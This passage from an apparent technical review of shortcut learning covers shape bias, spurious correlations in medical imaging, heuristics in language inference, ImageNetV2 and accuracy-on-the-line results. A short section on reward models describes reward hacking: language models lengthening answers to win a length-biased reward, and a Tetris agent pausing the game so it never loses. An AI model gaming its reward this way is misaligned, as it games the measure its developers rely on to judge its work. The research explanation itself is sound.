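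Burgert and colleagues found the vision transformer (ViT) hardly distinguishable from a ResNet-50 with modern training, although a ViT compares patches from all over an image, which should make global shape easier to use. CLIP matched people most closely. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the captions in CLIP's training data direct learning towards the meaning of a scene. But CLIP also learned from different images than the other networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the images. All the networks they compared date from 2023 or earlier.

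Different training data can also bring networks up to human accuracy on some tests of shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report human-level accuracy for networks trained on sequences of views of a scene together with information about the viewer's movement. This is evidence against the idea that neural networks cannot in principle perceive shape as well as people do. It does not contradict the *iScience* results, because the experiments test the perception of three-dimensional form rather than the naming of silhouettes.

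### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues thought that a network relying on shape would cope better with damaged images, because noise, rain and snow change textures more than outlines. Their ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried, although it had not trained on any of them. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of damage, where AlexNet has a corruption error of 100, a network trained on both ordinary and stylised images scored 69.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. Stylised images can improve robustness without reducing accuracy on clean photographs. Stylised training alone reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of image and then on ordinary ones again gave 76.7%.

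Training on stylised images increases a network's shape bias, but it also exposes the network to a huge variety of surfaces, which could produce robustness by itself. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues as evidence that stylisation can help independently of shape bias. This is consistent with the exception in the original results, where the network trained on stylised images was more vulnerable to blur. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the overall outline, so a network relying on global shape should tolerate it. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges.

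Hermann and colleagues' augmentation experiments gave similar results. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% as shape bias rose from 19.5% to 48.7%. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches. A 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper, cited by Burgert and colleagues, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

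A better measure of shape might predict robustness more reliably. Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise simply because a network gets worse at recognising textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) instead measures how well a network recognises objects from the arrangement of their parts, using pictures in which the same pieces form different objects. BagNets score at chance on this test, as expected. Networks with higher scores tend to be more robust to noise, but a correlation across different networks does not establish the cause. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) also avoids the choice between shape and texture. Its benchmark has 68,200 greyscale renderings of 200 objects from different viewpoints and scores a representation by matching each image to its nearest neighbours.

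More shape bias can also do harm. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard CNN with one whose filters cover a wider area, which makes it more shape-biased. They took both networks already trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer for each dataset.

| Dataset | Standard network | More shape-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 75.1% |
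| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The shape-biased network gained 2 or 3 points on sketches and silhouettes and lost 26.5 points on dog breeds, many of which have similar outlines and differ mainly in their coats. Coat texture predicts breed in almost any photograph, so it is a stable feature for that task. It becomes a shortcut only when the network is used on images that don't show the coat as the training images did, such as line drawings.

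## Shortcuts found in medicine, science and language

A dog-breed classifier that relies on coat texture can work well on photographs but fail on line drawings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks follow this pattern. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as everyday use.

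### Rules that agree on one test and differ on another

Their framework arranges decision rules in nested sets:

$$\text{intended rule} \subset \text{work on fresh i.i.d. data} \subset \text{fit the training set} \subset \text{all rules}.$$

Testing a rule on fresh examples from the training distribution shows whether it has only memorised the training set. A shortcut works on those examples too, so detecting it requires shifted data.

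Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network with three layers easily classified new images of the same kind, but it did no better than guessing once location no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the training images, because the moons are also smaller than the stars:

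| Rule | Fresh images from the training distribution | Locations randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the shape | works | works | works |
| Count the white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Check the location | works | fails | works |

Geirhos and colleagues therefore want tests on shifted data to become standard practice. They want each test to have a clear shift and a well-defined right answer, and to be difficult for most current models. The difficulty helps research progress, but we can't estimate how often models fail in general from tests chosen because models fail them. Each test also exposes only the shortcut rules that stop working under its particular shift, so a network that passes with randomised locations may still be counting pixels.

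The framework depends on what people intend, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is subjective. The definition of a stable feature avoids this problem because it depends only on where the model will be used.

### When accuracy falls in a new place

Researchers notice most suspected shortcuts when a model performs badly in a new setting. The standard example, networks that fail to recognise cows away from grass, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery and colleagues. *WildIng* (2026) combines their camera-trap photographs from the southwestern United States with photographs from the African savanna to test how well wildlife classifiers perform when the region changes.

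A change of region alters the background and can alter much else. *WildIng* describes poor light at night, motion blur, plants that hide part of the animal, and animals too close to the camera. If a classifier does worse on such photographs, the background is only one of several possible causes.

The best-known medical case is also open to several explanations. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals outside their training data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals. It had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. It could then use how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make a reasonable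 prediction with little information from the lungs.

A calculation shows how far hospital identity alone can go. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many X-rays, and 30% of patients at one and 2% at the other have pneumonia. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score. About 94% of all the patients with pneumonia come from that hospital, but only 42% of those without it. The AUC, which counts ties as half, is

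$$0.94 \times 0.58 + \tfrac12(0.94 \times 0.42 + 0.06 \times 0.58) \approx 0.76.$$

Within either hospital, all patients have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would therefore reveal this extreme shortcut without X-rays from a third hospital.

The two findings about the pneumonia detector make a shortcut likely but do not prove it. A network can encode the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, just as shape can be decodable from a representation without affecting the output. New hospitals may also have different patients, machines and standards for diagnosing pneumonia, any of which could lower accuracy.

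*XRDiff* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy that probably has a cause other than a shortcut. The model predicts a crystal's structure from its powder X-ray diffraction pattern, a curve whose peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. It was trained on simulated patterns. On real ones, its first attempt matched the true structure less than 1% of the time when it used the full pattern. Simulated patterns lack the artefacts of real measurements, so the network could not have learned to associate those artefacts with particular crystals. Adding background noise to the training patterns improved the results substantially, whereas altering only the peaks helped little, which suggests that the network failed because the noise was unfamiliar.

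Shortcuts can also exist without lowering accuracy on the usual test. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks that estimate the proportions of two crystalline phases in a titanium alloy, again from X-ray diffraction. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network had pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 experimental patterns and reached similarly high accuracy.

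Robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, showed that the first network used background texture and pixel noise. The second used the Bragg reflections, the peaks that carry the information about the crystal. Background noise can predict the composition only if the two varied together in the data, perhaps because the team measured similar samples on the same day. With only 250 patterns, a chance correlation might be enough. The simulated patterns probably helped because the second network learned the physically relevant feature from them before it could learn the noise.

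### Changing the correlation in the data

A stronger test varies the correlation between the suspected shortcut and the label, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging is a new kind of medical imaging in which a scanner sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The task was to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from images of the calf. The data covered 295 people, each scanned with one of two devices of the same scanner model.

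Each device left its own marks on the images. One had a ring-shaped noise pattern and broken sensors that caused streaks. The other had some sensors that responded slightly too early. The team corrected these faults as well as they could, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, the AUC was 0.98 when the network had images at several wavelengths of light. The AUC for diagnosing the disease was much lower, at about 0.77.

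Bender and colleagues controlled the correlation by selecting people so that device and diagnosis had a chosen phi coefficient $\varphi$, which is 0 for no association and $\pm 1$ for a perfect one. If half the people are ill and each device scans half of them, a $\varphi$ of size 0.5 means that the device matches the diagnosis for 75% of people. A diagnosis with an AUC of 0.77 is right about 70% of the time, assuming equal class sizes and normally distributed scores with equal spread. Guessing from the device alone would therefore be more accurate than examining the leg. As with colour in Coloured MNIST, the predictor with the lowest training risk has to use the shortcut.

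The team trained one set of networks with $\varphi = -0.5$ and another with $\varphi = 0$, then tested both on data with different values of $\varphi$.

- The networks trained with the correlation did well when the test data had an equally strong or stronger correlation in the same direction. Their AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed.
- The networks trained without it had a stable AUC on all the test sets.

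The second result rules out the explanation that the test sets with a weak or reversed correlation were simply harder. Accuracy by device confirmed the cause, showing that networks trained with the correlation tended to diagnose disease on one device and health on the other. This bias appeared even at a training $\varphi$ of size 0.25. At a perfect correlation, the networks' predictions depended only on the device.

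The two devices were different versions of the same model, so identical units might differ less. A transformer showed the same pattern as the convolutional network in the main experiments, so the main result does not depend on the choice of network. Even with the correlation removed ($\varphi = 0$), the early layers carried more information about the device than about the disease, which could matter if someone reused those layers for another task.

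In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had already traced a bias in photoacoustic models to another shortcut, the patient's sex. Bender and colleagues found that the images in their data depended more strongly on the device than on sex, before and after the corrections.

### Auditing a dataset before training

Bender and colleagues describe the risk with two terms from *Data AUDIT* (2023). The utility of an attribute is the amount of information that it gives about the label, and its detectability is how well a network can recover it from the input. A shortcut needs both. The photoacoustic device was detectable in every experiment, but it did harm only when the choice of patients gave it utility. At a 75% match, that utility is

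$$1 - H(0.75) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable and the label itself carries 1 bit.

Researchers can measure both quantities before training a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduces an auditing tool called G-AUDIT, which plots every recorded attribute of a dataset by utility and detectability. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes the results of the project, a collaboration between Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In a set of medical images, the attributes with the highest risk were the height and width of the image and the year of collection. In a set of health records, the doctor's clinical specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

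An audit of this kind can suggest attributes to test that few people would have thought to check, such as the width of an image. It cannot establish what a particular model has learned, and it covers only recorded attributes. If nobody had recorded which device scanned each person, an audit of the photoacoustic data would have missed the device.

### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature in an input and leave the rest alone, as with the grey backgrounds on Waterbirds. Experimental psychologists have long used this method on animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

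The Jerusalem Post reported on a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate doctors' ink markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images with markings. If doctors mark the lesions that look more suspicious, though, marked harmless lesions may be harder to classify than unmarked ones. Two photographs of the same lesion that differ only in the ink would rule out this explanation. They are called a counterfactual pair because they show what the classifier would have predicted if the ink had been different.

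Researchers can create many counterfactual pairs when the shortcut is a digital trace. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the mostly invisible marks that cameras and image processing leave in photographs. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail in a pattern that depends on its settings. These marks can predict content because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

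The team planted such a correlation in ImageNet. They randomly assigned each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's combination with probability $p$ and a random combination otherwise. Even at $p = 100\%$, the combination narrows the choice to about 45 classes, so a network still has to use the visible content to choose among them.

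They tested each network on the original test photographs and on copies recompressed by the same rule as its training images. As $p$ rose, accuracy on the recompressed copies increased. Accuracy on the originals hardly changed when the correlation was weak, but fell more and more as the correlation grew strong. The two test sets show the same objects, so the opposite trends must come from the compression.

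A second experiment set compression against content using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the training images with the most similar representations. In one condition, a test image had the same processing as the training images of its own class and different processing from all the others. In the other, it shared its processing with the wrong classes. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much processing affects the classifier, and it grew as the planted correlation became stronger. Training on the JPEG correlation also made other traces easier to decode, including the make of the camera, so the networks had become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

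These experiments show that networks will use such traces when the traces predict the class well enough. The amount of harm the natural correlations do is less certain. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly equal to $p$ for the planted correlations. V is only 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but they had also trained on different images with slightly different recipes.

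The team also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, chosen so that the association between camera settings and topics was weak, natural or strong. Networks trained on the strong set were most affected by the traces and recognised content least well. However, choosing images by topic also changes which topics the networks learn about, which could explain part of the difference in recognition.

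### Word overlap in language inference

In language, researchers can write the test examples themselves and so design them around a suspected rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of the MultiNLI dataset. They suspected that networks asked whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) answer "yes" whenever the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, and they tested for three versions of this rule:

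| Answer "yes" if the hypothesis is ... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting examples in MultiNLI | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

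(Each row of counts includes the rows below it.)

The word-overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the examples to which it applies. The 261 exceptions are less informative than they seem, because a network can handle 133 of them with the negation shortcut. In those 133, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. The rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. The team kept the sentences plausible and chose verbs that were common in similar constructions in the networks' training data, so that unfamiliar language would not explain mistakes.

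All four networks tested, including BERT, did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules give the correct answer. Where the rules fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. Accuracy far below chance in only one half suggests that the networks were following a systematic rule, since general difficulty with the sentences would have caused mistakes in both halves.

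The scores could also have another explanation. Every pair in HANS satisfies the overlap rule, so a network that answered "yes" to any sentence of this style would get the same scores. Testing the networks on similar sentences with little overlap would separate the two explanations. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the networks' behaviour is consistent with the rules. There is less doubt about one of the four networks, which ignores word order by design and so cannot distinguish "the judge calls the lawyer" from "the lawyer calls the judge".

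BERT has access to word order, and it did somewhat better on some constructions. It was correct 39% of the time in cases such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". But its accuracy was 0% when the subject and object changed places. McCoy and colleagues cite separate evidence that BERT can make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to tell a subject from an object. BERT therefore probably had the relevant grammatical information but did not use it for inference.

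The training data seem to be a large part of the cause, because adding examples like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe. Architecture also mattered. A network that received the grammatical structure of each sentence did markedly better on some of the misleading pairs than two other networks trained on the same data.

These scores are from 2019 and cannot be applied to the language models of 2026, which are far larger and trained on far more text, but researchers can use the same method to test the newer models. Suppose most chemistry questions in a model's training data share one sentence pattern. To find out whether the model relies on that pattern, a researcher could reword the chemistry questions and also put questions from other subjects into the chemistry pattern. If the pattern is a shortcut, rewording should lower accuracy on chemistry, and the questions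 from other subjects should produce answers that belong to the wrong subject.

### Length and style in reward models

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, usually by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

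where $r$ is the score. This is the logistic loss with the difference between the two scores as the margin, so a reward model is open to the same shortcuts as any other classifier trained by ERM. Length is an obvious candidate. If people chose the longer answer in 70% of the pairs, a reward model that measured only length would predict 70% of their choices. Headings, lists and a confident tone could become shortcuts in the same way.

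The training process itself then changes the distribution. When a developer trains a language model to get high scores, and longer answers score higher, the model's answers grow longer. They may soon be longer than any that people compared, and at that point extra length may no longer make an answer better. Geirhos and colleagues consider this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, a form of shortcut learning. Their example is a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so it could never lose.

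Counterfactual pairs are a good test here too. A researcher can add a sentence with no new information to an answer and compare the two scores. The padded answer is no better than the original, so a higher score is strong evidence of a length shortcut. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the reward model may favour length but penalise the repetition more. Comparing naturally long and short answers would not isolate the shortcut, since long answers often contain more useful information.

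## How accuracy changes on naturally shifted data

Most of the tests described so far target one suspected shortcut, so they cannot show how much accuracy a model loses when data change for ordinary reasons. A more neutral test is to collect a well-known dataset again and evaluate existing models on the new examples. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

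### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

The makers of ImageNet collected candidate photographs from sources such as the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with new Flickr photographs from a similar period. They showed workers grids of 48 candidates for a class, and at least ten workers judged each image. They computed each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it for its class, and mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to measure theirs too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

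All the models they tested did worse on the new set, usually called ImageNetV2:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

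Chance cannot explain the drop, since 10,000 images determine a model's accuracy to within about one point. Overfitting to the original test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models, also seems unlikely to be the main cause. If later models had improved mainly by fitting those particular images, their gains should have been smaller on new ones. But each extra point of accuracy on the original set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and with about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, where drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have caused an equal drop in every model, but they consider a difference between the two distributions much more likely.

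They also built two other test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher for the ten most-selected images in each class. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

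### The dispute over image selection

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, and the errors do not cancel when the images come from different pools.

Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear image and 50% would select an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet images are clear but only 40% of the Flickr candidates are, because ImageNet has already been filtered. By Bayes' rule, among images that exactly seven of ten workers selected, 66% of those from ImageNet are clear, compared with 25% of those from Flickr. The Flickr images are therefore harder on average, even though both groups have the same measured selection frequency.

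To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained. This estimate depends on the statistical method, as two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Recht and colleagues' data also support the explanation. When Engstrom's team repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

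Most of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 probably comes from images that people also find less clear. This loss is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts, because a classifier that used only stable features would also do worse on unclear images. ImageNetV2 is still a striking case of distribution shift, because a team tried hard to reproduce the original distribution and missed it by enough to lower accuracy by about 8 points.

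### Accuracy on the line

Although accuracy fell, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and let the probability of a correct answer be $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

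$$\text{acc} = \Phi\Big(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}.$$

On every test set, the probit of accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, is a linear function of skill, so the probits on any two test sets are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the originals, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. The five models in the table nearly do, losing between 0.31 and 0.36, even though their original accuracies range from 35% to 83%.

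In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in many other settings. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy on probit scales. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on another reconstruction of its test set, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variance. Changing the architecture, the training time or the number of training images moved models along the same line.

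Two of their shifts come from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In FMoW-WILDS, models classify land use in satellite images. They train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, with accuracy measured in the region where they do worst. The line explained 98% of the variance. In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify animals in photos from camera traps that were not in the training set. The line explained 88% of the variance for networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% for networks trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

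The bounds from domain adaptation theory do not predict such regularity. They can pin down a model's test accuracy only when it has to be close to its training accuracy, whereas these accuracies are far apart and still predictable. Miller and colleagues prove that a line can arise when inputs in each of two classes are normally distributed around $\pm\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. Let the shift multiply the class mean by $\alpha$, multiply the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and move the mean by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $u$ of length 1,

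$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}) = \frac{u^\top\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\alpha\, u^\top\mu + \beta\, u^\top\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $u$, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes and the probit is multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.7, an accuracy of 84% falls to 76%, and an accuracy of 98% falls to about 92%.

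The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. A reversed shortcut violates this condition because it shifts the data along a direction that training has given weight.

### Effective robustness

When more accurate models also do better under shift, a new training method can look robust merely because it raises accuracy everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. If $\beta(x)$ is now the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

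$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)).$$

For example, Recht and colleagues' fit predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of about $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$ for a model that scores 80% on the original set. If the model scores 70.6% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some method intended to increase robustness. One of the natural shifts was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet almost as well as it predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. Some ObjectNet labels are doubtful, but accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for them. Robustness to artificial changes such as added noise at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts.

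Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. Among accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

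A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues also tested models on the hardest frame for each model in a short stretch of video. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset. But ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than those without it, because the training had also greatly reduced their accuracy on ordinary frames.

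### When more accurate models do worse

The earlier example with shape and colour shows when the line should slope the other way. Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 90% of the time in training. Consider classifiers that follow colour on a random share $q$ of objects and shape on the rest. Their in-distribution accuracy is $75 + 15q$ per cent. What happens under shift depends on how reliable colour still is:

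| How often colour is right after the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Effect of one extra point of in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $75 + 5q$ | gain of 0.33 points |
| 75% | $75$ | none |
| 10% | $75 - 65q$ | loss of 4.3 points |

Colour is unstable in all three rows. In the first row, the accuracy of a classifier that always follows colour drops from 90% to 80%, but it is still the best classifier in the family. The line can therefore rise even when classifiers rely heavily on an unstable feature, as long as that feature remains more useful than the alternative.

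Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital that stains and scans its samples differently. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same data. They froze ten trained networks and refitted each one's last layer for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital, though their in-distribution accuracies differed only slightly. To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features.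 Across these, accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell.

When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the last epoch, the points formed a roughly vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. They suspect earlier studies missed inverse relations because they sampled models this way. Their clearest examples come from networks trained with the diversity penalty, which ordinary training does not use, but they also found inverse relations without it, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. One of the four was Waterbirds, whose shift is artificial, and another involved papers from different years.

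Engineers usually choose the stopping time and other settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. If accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on this held-out data rises, they reject the models that would do best in use.

Shortcuts are one possible cause of a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to cause one. They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

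### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), reject the reading of the rising lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare outside the laboratory. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most leading benchmarks still show the line. ERM often has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, which they attribute to the absence of shifts that would expose its reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers recommend benchmarks without the line for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

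The argument is convincing about what the benchmarks can test. If colour still predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, a method won't score better on those data by ignoring it. But the benchmarks may still represent ordinary use, if most new hospitals and cameras preserve most correlations and complete reversals are unusual. The line alone can't show whether this is so, because it depends on which shifts the benchmark makers included.

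A second paper looks inside the test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for large subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower:

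| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from a different photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
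| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays the correlation was $0.86$, but on the subset of 55,000 it was $-0.60$. This is possible because, in an average, a large gain on a few examples can outweigh a small loss on many. If one model scores 72% on the subset and 60% on the rest, and another scores 70% and 80%, the second is better overall by about 3 points, although it is worse on the subset, which contains 77% of the patients.

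Searching through thousands of subsets can produce false discoveries, so the team measured the correlations on models that were not used in the search. The X-ray correlation weakened but remained when the two sets of models had different architectures. The difficulty of the examples alone does not explain it, because the correlation was close to zero on the examples that were misclassified most often.

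Wrong labels are harder to exclude. A better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and have it counted as an error, which also produces a falling line. That could matter for the 250 sketches, but it seems unlikely that most of the 55,000 X-rays were mislabelled. The subset also had almost the same proportion of healthy patients as the full set, so a general tendency to over-diagnose cannot be the whole explanation. Hidden shortcuts are therefore plausible, but the results don't identify them.

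Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model that performs best on average could be the worst for up to three quarters of new data. A correlation of $-0.3$ or even $-0.6$ across models describes a tendency and does not imply that the top model comes last.

### Underspecification

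On Camelyon17, in-distribution accuracy is almost useless for predicting which model will work at the new hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The cow and camel classifiers with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ are an example, because they give different answers only on half-hidden animals.

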